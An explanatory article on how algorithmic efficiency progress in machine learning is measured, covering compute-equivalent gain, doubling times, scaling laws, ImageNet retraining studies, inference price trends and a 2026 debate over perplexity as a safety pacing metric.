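# Measuring algorithmic efficiency progress in machine learning, and how uneven it has been

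## What algorithmic efficiency is and why its history matters

Algorithmic efficiency progress in machine learning is the fall over time in the computation or data needed to train a system to a given level of performance. For example, later research groups matched the accuracy of a 2012 photograph classifier using far fewer arithmetic operations. They had better methods, so they would have saved operations even on the same chips. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, count algorithmic innovation as one of three drivers of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), alongside data and the amount of computation available for training. Algorithmic innovation is the hardest of the three to quantify because ideas, unlike chips or words of text, have no obvious unit. Much of the research on the subject has gone into finding one.

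### Training and what it costs

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next example. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The average prediction error is called the loss, and lower is better. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally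 likely tokens.

A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. It measures the amount of work done, whereas chip makers use the nearly identical abbreviation FLOPS for speed, in operations per second.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training the kind of network behind today's language models takes about six FLOPs per parameter for every token of training text. Two of the six (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make the prediction, and the other four to work out how to correct the parameter. Training compute C is therefore about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens,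 so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOPs. By early 2026 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOPs, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

A better method can reduce the computation needed for training by doing less arithmetic on each example, or by learning more from each example so that training needs fewer of them. In some fields, examples are scarcer than computation. A program that learns a video game by playing it may need millions of frames, so researchers in that field tend to measure sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a program needs to reach a given score.

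### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Computer scientists can judge sorting methods by how the number of operations grows with the length of the list, because every method arrives at the same correct answer. Neural networks give approximate answers, and research papers have mostly reported higher scores without regard to the compute used. Hernandez and Brown argue that these scores are hard to combine into one measure of progress. Some are accuracies, while others are game ratings or translation scores. Similar gains on the same scale can also mean different things. A rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% removes nearly all the remaining errors, while a rise from 89% to 94% removes less than half. Hernandez and Brown instead hold performance fixed and measure how much compute each method needs to reach it.

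Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) named this idea "compute-equivalent gain" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, and most later work uses that name. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which an older method's training compute would have to grow to match the new method's performance. They devised the measure for improvements that developers add after the main training run, such as access to a web browser, but the same definition applies to training methods.

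In a hypothetical example, a language model trained with an older method reaches a loss of 3.0 using 10^21 FLOPs. A newer method reaches 2.8 with the same compute. In further runs, the older method needs 4 × 10^21 FLOPs to reach 2.8, so the newer method's compute-equivalent gain is 4.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated older method. In the example, the second model has an effective compute of 4 × 10^21 FLOPs, although the laboratory used only a quarter of that. Suppose that next year the laboratory keeps the newer method and uses five times as many FLOPs. If the gain is still 4 at the larger scale, effective compute will be twenty times that of the first model. Because efficiency gains multiply the effect of added training compute, even a modest yearly gain matters a lot when training compute is also growing.

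The gain from a new method can depend on the compute budget, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as a function of compute, f(C): the newer method with compute C/f(C) matches the older method with compute C. If f is constant, one measurement is enough to determine it, and a small laboratory saves the same proportion of compute as a large one. If f rises with C, the method is a scale-dependent innovation. A university group might then correctly measure a twofold gain from the same method that gives a company a 20-fold gain.

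Every gain is measured against an older baseline algorithm, and a weak baseline makes the gain look larger. Davidson and colleagues also caution that a gain of 5 on one test does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra training compute tends to raise performance on many tasks at once, while a particular technique may help with only a few.

### Doubling times and logarithms

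Studies usually report the pace of progress as a doubling time, the time it takes for efficiency to double and the compute needed for a fixed level of performance to halve. If the doubling time is T months, a year contains 12/T doublings, so efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. All three doubling times in the table appear in published estimates for images or text.

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Yearly factor | Factor over ten years |
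|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 0.75 | 1.68 | about 180 |
| 9 months | 1.33 | 2.52 | about 10,000 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2.83 | about 33,000 |

The ten-year totals in the last column are imprecise, because a difference of one month, well within the error of any estimate so far, changes the total threefold.

A doubling time is calculated by dividing the length of a period by the number of times efficiency doubled during it. A 64-fold gain over eight years is six doublings in 96 months, or one every 16 months. Because this is an average, it would be the same whether efficiency rose steadily for eight years or stayed flat for five, jumped 64-fold all at once, and then stayed flat again. Identifying such jumps requires looking at the separate innovations.

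Successive gains multiply, so comparing innovations' contributions requires logarithms. Suppose three innovations bring gains of 2, 4 and 8, for a total of 64. They contribute one, two and three of the six doublings, so their log shares are a sixth, a third and a half. In general, an innovation's log share is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain, in any base. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to attribute about 20% of a 20,000-fold total to one network design that brought a roughly sevenfold gain.

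The same reasoning converts the size of an innovation into time. At one doubling every 16 months, an eightfold gain equals four years of ordinary progress arriving at once, which is a reasonable first idea of what a jump would be. But the shares add up to one only if the gains multiply. Two innovations that fix the same weakness give less together than the product of their separate gains, and Gundlach and colleagues found such overlaps when they tested combinations.

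### Network designs and scaling laws

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, applying the same few weights at every position. A filter that detects an edge in one corner therefore works everywhere, and the network needs far fewer parameters than one with a separate connection for every pixel. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced the landmark example, AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters and was trained to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. Its accuracy later became the fixed target for measuring progress in vision.

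For years, the usual tool for processing text was the recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and carries a running summary forward. In a plain recurrent network, the influence of early items fades quickly during training. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM, a variant with a memory and learned gates that control access to it, so that information can survive a long gap. An LSTM still must finish one position before starting the next, which wastes hardware that could do many calculations at once.

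The Transformer removes that constraint. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped recurrence and relied on attention, which updates each position with a mixture of the others, weighted by relevance. The model can process all positions at once during training, and any two words are a single step apart regardless of their distance in the text. On English-to-German translation, their larger model beat the best earlier combination of models while using under a third as many training FLOPs. Nearly all leading language models now descend from this design.

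Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict loss from training compute, or from model size and amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of Transformer language models falls as a power law, proportional to C^(−0.05) when compute (C) is the limit. Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by only about 3%, and lowering it by 10% takes roughly eight times the compute. Because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute, compute-equivalent gains look dramatic and are sensitive to small errors in measured loss. Similar regularities hold across many vision and language tasks, though *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) treats the reason for them as still open.

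A developer with a fixed budget must also decide how to divide it, since C ≈ 6ND means that a bigger model leaves room for less text. The Kaplan rule favours size. Model size should grow as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, so ten times the compute should buy a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and came to a different answer. One of their three methods fitted the formula

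L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, E is the part of it that no model could remove, and the other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. The exponents α and β come out nearly equal, and it follows that size and data should grow in step, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

This is the Chinchilla rule, named after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better across a wide range of tasks than an earlier model, Gopher, which used the same compute budget but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier error partly to the small models that Kaplan and colleagues had mostly used, and partly to a fixed schedule for lowering the learning rate,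 which made shorter training runs look less effective than they could be.

The correction counts as algorithmic progress because it gives a lower loss for the same FLOPs, even though it involved no new architecture. Its effect also depends on scale. When compute rises a thousandfold, the Kaplan rule calls for a model about 155 times as large and the Chinchilla rule for one about 32 times as large, so a developer who follows the Kaplan rule strays further from the best model size as compute grows. Both rules cover only training compute. Developers now often deliberately go well past 20 tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

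### Speed and smoothness

This raises two questions. The first is how fast efficiency has improved in image classification, language modelling, games, and reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. The second is whether the gains have come smoothly, from many small innovations, or in jumps, from a few large ones. Answering the first doesn't settle the second, because a field can improve quickly on average and owe most of that improvement to one idea. Scale-dependence makes the second question harder to answer, since an innovation can look minor when it first appears and have a large effect only as compute budgets grow, which leaves no clear date for the jump.

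Forecasters care about speed because faster progress makes any given capability affordable to more people sooner. They care about smoothness because a laboratory that found an innovation worth several years of ordinary progress, and kept it secret, could pull far ahead of its rivals and leave governments little warning. Either outcome would be much less likely if progress came in many small steps spread over many groups. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether to expect large jumps or small steps. Even if efficiency improved smoothly, capabilities might not. Bengio and colleagues point out that particular skills can appear abruptly while overall performance rises steadily. For example, language models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

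## Choosing the cost and the performance target

Anyone measuring algorithmic progress has to choose which resource to count and what level of performance to target, and the choice can change the estimate more than tenfold.

### Counting the cost

FLOPs are the usual unit because a given training run has the same count regardless of the chip or its price. But training also takes time and money, and both can fall while the number of operations stays the same.

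Wall-clock time, the hours a run takes from start to finish, falls whenever a developer adds chips, even though the total work does not shrink. It also falls when better software keeps the chips busier. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, cites FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that moves less data in and out of a chip's memory and made some training setups three times as fast. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, one 9% gain came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the model ran on. Neither improvement shows up in a FLOP count. Such gains are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity, so a group that already uses 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 this way.

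Measuring in dollars combines all of this with prices. Hernandez and Brown compared FLOPs and dollars on a single target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network. Its top five predictions include the right class for 92.9% of ImageNet test photographs. The FLOPs needed to reach that accuracy fell about tenfold in four years. In DawnBench, a public contest to train networks quickly and cheaply, the cost of reaching the same accuracy started at $2,323. Less than a year after the contest was announced, the best entry cost $12.60, which is 184 times less. Efficiency measured in dollars therefore doubled seven and a half times in under a year, while efficiency measured in FLOPs doubled a little over three times in four years.

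Hernandez and Brown say that the dollar figure combines better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip. Even if the contestants had achieved the whole tenfold saving in FLOPs, the other three improvements would still account for a further factor of 18. Dollars are the right unit for estimating how many groups can afford to train a system, but they are badly misleading as a measure of how much of the saving came from better algorithms.

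Measuring cost in training samples, as is usual where data are scarcer than computation, can reverse a ranking based on FLOPs. To match AlexNet's performance, GoogLeNet (2014) needed 11 times fewer passes through the training photographs than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much arithmetic, so it used only 4.3 times fewer FLOPs. ShuffleNet (2017) needed just 3.8 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each took 5.5 times less arithmetic, so it used 21 times fewer FLOPs. GoogLeNet is therefore almost three times as efficient as ShuffleNet when measured by samples, but ShuffleNet is about five times as efficient when measured by FLOPs.

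All these figures cover only the final training run. Hernandez and Brown point out that some innovations make training more forgiving, so developers waste fewer attempts, and measuring only the final run misses this benefit. It can also overstate the gains from automated searches for better network designs, which can reduce the computation needed for the final run but require a lot of it beforehand.

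### Choosing the target

A fixed accuracy on a fixed test is the simplest target, and anyone can check it. However, accuracy rises quickly at first and then flattens, so a small change in the target can greatly change the amount of training needed. Hernandez and Brown's headline result, a 44-fold gain over AlexNet, would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's training had stopped at 78.8% accuracy rather than 79.1%.

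Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum achievable score, a problem called saturation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is near 93%. Close to that ceiling, models of very different ability get nearly the same score, and the test no longer separates a better method from a slightly luckier one. There is a similar problem near the guessing level. A test like MMLU therefore gives useful targets for only a few years, which is short for measuring a trend.

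Using a fixed loss as the target avoids some of these problems. Loss changes smoothly, involves no pass mark or faulty answer key, and is linked to compute by scaling laws. But losses are comparable only between models that predict the same text and split it into tokens the same way, unless the difference in tokens is corrected for. Loss is also a poor guide to which tasks a model can do.

A composite index combines many tests into a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, which places models and tests on a common scale of ability and difficulty (hugobowne, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). Models don't all have to be run on every test, so new tests can replace saturated ones while scores stay comparable over time. The drawback is that a point on the index has no natural meaning, so a researcher must still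 work out how much extra compute would have raised a score by one point.

Even the broad history of progress looks different depending on the performance measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024. When performance is measured by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

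Developers can also tune a model to a test, for instance by training it on material that closely resembles the questions. This raises the score more than general ability, so efficiency seems to improve faster than it really has. Epoch AI judges that this warrants only slightly more scepticism about estimates of fast progress, because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks. Tuning can also bias a comparison the other way. AlexNet's designers worked hard to reach its accuracy, while the designers of later networks were aiming higher, so those networks would probably look even more efficient if someone tuned them to match AlexNet's accuracy.

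Easy targets tend to make algorithms look less important than they are. They take little compute to reach, so they reveal little of the benefit of an innovation whose advantage grows with scale. They are also targets that the old method could already reach, so they miss gains on tasks it couldn't do. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games. They guess that scaling it up to play Go as well as AlphaGo, which beat a world champion in 2016, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody would pay for that experiment, so the gain isn't measured, and they think their own figure may be a serious underestimate as a result. Difficulty does not always matter, though. In image classification, they found a doubling time of 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and 17 months at ResNet-50's.

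### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the choice of target became a policy question. Language models first learn to predict text in pretraining, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for solving problems and giving useful answers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, and proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

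He also published OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, which is the same thing as loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models below 0.8. OpenAI had tested the 13 models in the series on held-out material from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The capability index had sped up almost two years earlier.

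On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree to limit how capable their systems may become and prove they have safeguards before each increase. As Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they backed perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

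Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection was that pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on its own version of the capability index, illustrate this.

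| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

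Kaplan also objected that developers can shift the measured loss by changing the training mix or the format of the evaluation, and that a cap on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. Developers usually want their models to look better on benchmarks, but a cap would give them a reason to make their models look worse.

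The two companies disagree mainly about whether loss is reliable enough to base a safety limit on. Pachocki had himself listed its weaknesses: it is hard to compare across laboratories, it misses advances outside pretraining, it is far removed from practical evaluations, and the floor below which it cannot fall is unknown.

The work that turned OpenAI's 2024 models into reasoning models counts as a large gain if the target is a score on a capability index, but as almost none if the target is loss. Loss is a good target for comparing pretraining methods. A study of overall capability needs scores on tasks, and it has to include the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A curve of loss against release date doesn't measure efficiency, because loss also falls when developers train with more compute.

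### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

Inference means running a trained model, which uses compute every time a user asks a question. Inference efficiency can improve while training efficiency gets worse, for example when developers train a small model on much more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio.

Training efficiency affects who can build a system, while inference efficiency affects how many copies a given stock of chips can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats inference efficiency as the relevant measure of whether AI systems could speed up AI research by working as researchers, because it determines how many of them can run. In image classification, training and inference efficiency seem to have improved at a similar pace. Hernandez and Brown found that inference efficiency improved 18-fold in five years at AlexNet's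 accuracy and tenfold in three and a half years at ResNet-50's, though they had data from very few models.

For language models, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, inferred the rate from prices. They collected the lowest available price per token for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark. Long-winded reasoning models therefore get no credit for cheap tokens. They then fitted

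log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

where t is time and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The main sample contained only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. Competition could have caused part of that drop by reducing profit margins, so Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. Prices for those fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. The cost of a given amount of hardware performance was also falling by about 30% a year, and removing that effect left a factor of 3.2, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. For a set of competition mathematics problems, the central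 estimate was 3.3.

"About three times a year" is a reasonable central estimate, but it depends heavily on the sample. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, not only those on the price-performance frontier, the hardware-adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond was 0.85, which means no measurable progress. They argue that many models are built for speed or for other skills, so a user looking for the cheapest way to reach a given score would ignore them. That is fair, but it means the estimate describes models on the frontier, not models in general. The rate also varied with the difficulty of the target. Before adjusting for hardware, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

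"Algorithmic" here also covers everything except hardware and profit margins, including better data. Byrnes argues that the main cause is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then pass scores that used to require a large model. Byrnes offers this as a proposal, without a measurement, and acknowledges having no experience of training language models. The proposal fits the faster fall at high scores, and Gundlach and colleagues also suggest distillation as a possible reason for that pattern. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) names other contributors, including longer training of small models and speculative sampling, where a small model drafts text for a large one to check, and treats the overall rate as an open question. If Byrnes is right, inference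 prices at a fixed score would fall more slowly once the largest models stopped improving.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Distillation also accounts for much of the difference between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute that later developers need to match an existing capability. Frontier progress is the gain in efficiency available to developers trying to reach a new capability first.

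Catching up to an existing model can be much faster than surpassing it. The follower knows the goal is achievable, can skip the leader's failed experiments, can tune a small model to a known target and can often train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a compressed copy of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. In a catch-up estimate, that would count as a roughly 33-fold gain. But the saving was possible only because BERT already existed, so a team trying to surpass BERT could not have saved compute in the same way.

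The price trend also depends on the performance target. While the price of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose three- to 18-fold a year.

A catch-up rate can also underestimate progress at the frontier. The AlphaGo example suggests that the largest gains may come just before a capability first appears, when no one can measure them. Since either rate can be higher, neither is a reliable estimate of the other.

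A published rate of algorithmic progress should therefore state:

- the unit of cost, and whether it includes failed runs, design searches and the training of any larger model whose outputs were used;
- the test and the score, and roughly how much compute it takes to get there;
- whether the saving is in training or in inference;
- the baseline algorithm and the period;
- which models are in the sample, and why the others are not;
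- whether it describes catching up or moving the frontier;
- the margin of error.

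## Measuring progress in image classification

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to retrain old and new networks to the same accuracy and compare the FLOPs each needed. Image classification suits this method because researchers have kept using ImageNet since AlexNet's success on it in 2012, so they can compare networks from many different years using the same accuracy target.

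### Retraining networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy (the right class is among the network's five best guesses). Their own copy of AlexNet reached this level after 90 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the 1.28 million training photographs. They then trained more than a dozen later networks, mostly with open-source code and its recommended settings, and noted how many epochs each took to catch up. Training compute is then a simple product:

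training compute = FLOPs per photograph × photographs per epoch × epochs

AlexNet uses about 0.77 billion FLOPs to classify a photograph and about three times as many to train on it. Its 90 epochs of training take 2.7 × 10^17 FLOPs in total. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needs half as many FLOPs per photograph and only 4 epochs, for a total of 6 × 10^15 FLOPs, which is 44 times less than AlexNet. The table lists every network that set a new record, with dates from OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked.

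| Network | Published | Training compute (10^15 FLOPs) | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving in FLOPs per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 266 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 61 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 24 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 13 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 11 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 6 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

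A 44-fold gain is about five and a half doublings in just under seven years, and Hernandez and Brown give the doubling time as 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double their transistor count every two years, would have cut the cost by a factor of 11. Progress was uneven. None of the networks Hernandez and Brown tested beat GoogLeNet for 31 months, and then the record was broken three times within 15 months.

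Some famous networks never appear in the table. ResNet-50 needed only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the target, and VGG-11 needed more than AlexNet did, although both reached much higher final accuracies. ResNet-50 was larger than the target required, and when Hernandez and Brown shrank it, its efficiency at AlexNet's accuracy rose 2.1-fold. A low target therefore favours small networks, and an important idea can first appear in a network that sets no record. ResNet's main innovation was the residual connection, which lets a layer's input skip past it, and both ShuffleNet and EfficientNet later used it.

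Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to residual connections, sparser connections between units, batch normalization (which rescales the values inside a network to keep training stable), automated searches for better designs, and networks of the right size for the target. They relied mostly on the original designers' accounts, plus a few experiments of their own, and they warn that designers have a reason to emphasize whatever is new. The separate gains don't simply multiply. Batch normalization had brought a 14-fold saving on an earlier network, and GoogLeNet, whose designers took their inspiration from sparsity, a 4.3-fold saving. Multiplied together, these would give a 60-fold saving, but ShuffleNet v2, which uses both ideas, gained only 25-fold.

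The series also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own efficiency gain over earlier methods, which Hernandez and Brown did not try to estimate. They think the first appearance of a new capability might improve efficiency by a factor of 100 or more. This omission limits the series as a test for sudden jumps, since AlexNet is an obvious candidate for one. Counting only the measured gains, they estimate that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold increase in FLOPs and a 25-fold gain from better algorithms.

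### How much depends on training choices

The 44-fold figure is sensitive to small decisions about training. Lowering the target slightly to 78.8%, the level AlexNet had reached after 62 epochs, cuts the gain to 30-fold. The doubling time changes less, since a 30-fold gain over the same period still means a doubling about every 17 months.

The learning-rate schedule matters more. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers lower it as training goes on. AlexNet's schedule cut it tenfold every 30 epochs. When Hernandez and Brown used abrupt cuts for the later networks too, many of them reached the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. The same networks reached it much sooner under a smoother schedule. A network that needs only 8 epochs would have counted as needing 31, nearly four times as many. Switching to the smoother schedule often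 raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. An error that large would also change the trend. If the total gain were 11-fold instead of 44-fold, efficiency would have doubled once every two years.

Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for the newer networks but left AlexNet on its original one, so part of the progress they measured may come from better schedules rather than better network design. That is still algorithmic progress, but in the table it appears as progress in the networks. The figure in the last row comes from a special run by EfficientNet's designers, who shortened the warm-up, an opening phase with a lower learning rate, from five epochs to one. The usual warm-up would have lasted longer than the four-epoch run.

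Other choices lower the estimate. The copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial weights than the original, which makes the baseline stronger, and the FLOP count doesn't capture gains from arithmetic at lower numerical precision. Measured accuracy also depends on the test procedure. The AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, while Hernandez and Brown measured 79.1% for the copy, using a single central crop of each photograph.

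### Estimating the rate from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, analyzed published results statistically instead of retraining models. They gathered about a hundred ImageNet results, recorded the year, estimated training compute and number of training images for each, and fitted a formula to separate the effects of these three factors on performance. They included at most three models from any one publication and excluded two kinds of model: re-implementations, whose reported performance they found unreliable, and networks designed by automated search, which they expected to scale differently.

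Their measure of performance, P, is top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network's single best guess is right. Leaving aside random noise, the model is

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₀ + a₁ · (year − 2012) + a₂ · ln(compute)

D = b₀ + b₁ · (year − 2012) + b₂ · ln(images)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula counts compute and images as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Because accuracy is a product, a shortage of either one holds it down no matter how plentiful the other is.

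With the central estimates, AlexNet's σ(C) is 0.71 and its σ(D) is 0.86, so the formula predicts an accuracy of 61%. If the year changes to 2019 but AlexNet's compute and images stay the same, the two factors rise to 0.88 and 0.87, and the predicted accuracy rises to 77%. In the model, that whole increase comes from better algorithms.

The formula is a relative of the Chinchilla scaling law. When both factors are close to 1, the error rate is roughly

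1 − P ≈ A/compute^0.154 + B/images^0.063

which has the same shape as the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, except that compute replaces model size and that A and B shrink every year as algorithms improve.

Algorithms act as multipliers here because the year and the logarithm of compute belong to the same sum. The estimates are 0.159 for a₁ and 0.154 for a₂, so a year of progress raises C as much as adding 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, to the natural logarithm of compute. That is the same as multiplying compute by 2.8. The doubling time is ln 2 × a₂/a₁, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the model to many random resamples of their data, a technique known as bootstrapping, which gave an average of 8.95 months and a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4. In yearly terms, that interval runs from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 10. (They also express the central rate as 101% a year, but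 this is in logarithmic units and means a factor of about 2.7, not 2.)

The corresponding multiplier for data is smaller, about 1.5 a year, and its uncertainty interval includes no progress at all. Better methods seem to have reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, but the evidence that they also reduced the number of images needed is weak.

The intervals are wide because several quite different sets of parameters explain the data almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add priors, mild assumptions that pull the parameters towards zero, to stop the data terms from taking unrealistic values. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, because they had too few models from the early years to estimate each year separately. They say their results don't show that the pace was constant, and the method would have produced a steady rate like the nine-month figure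 even if progress had come in jumps.

### Dividing the credit

The model can also be used to estimate how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to the improvement from one network to another. The answer depends on the order in which the changes are made. An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Erdil and Besiroglu cite, illustrates this.

In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt Yann LeCun and colleagues' 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, which had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 tiny images. The original data are probably lost, so Karpathy substituted shrunken digits from a later collection. The rebuilt network got 4.09% of the test digits wrong. He then added modern methods, including a different loss function, a newer rule for adjusting the weights, slightly shifted copies of the training images, and dropout, which randomly switches units off during training.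 The error fell to 1.59%. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as a gain without additional compute, but the improved network took almost four times as long to train, so some of the gain came from additional compute.

Karpathy also tried training on about seven times as many images, which cut the error from 4.09% to 2.74% with the old methods and from 1.59% to 1.25% with the modern ones. How much of the total improvement is attributed to methods and how much to data depends on which is changed first, and neither order is more correct. If the methods change first, they account for 2.50 percentage points and the data for only 0.34. If the data change first, they account for 1.35 points and the methods for 1.49.

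A Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory, averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. Here it attributes 2.0 points to the methods, including the longer training, and 0.85 to the data, or about 70% and 30% of the improvement. With three inputs there are six orders. Erdil and Besiroglu ran this calculation on the accuracies their formula predicts for pairs of well-known networks. The table gives four of the pairs. ViT-H/14 is a large Transformer adapted to images, and ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L are large convolutional networks.

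| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the study, rounds the overall split to 45% algorithms, 45% compute and 10% data. Better use of compute accounts for 4 to 11 times as much of the algorithmic share as better use of data. The split hardly changes when Erdil and Besiroglu measure the improvement on a logit scale.

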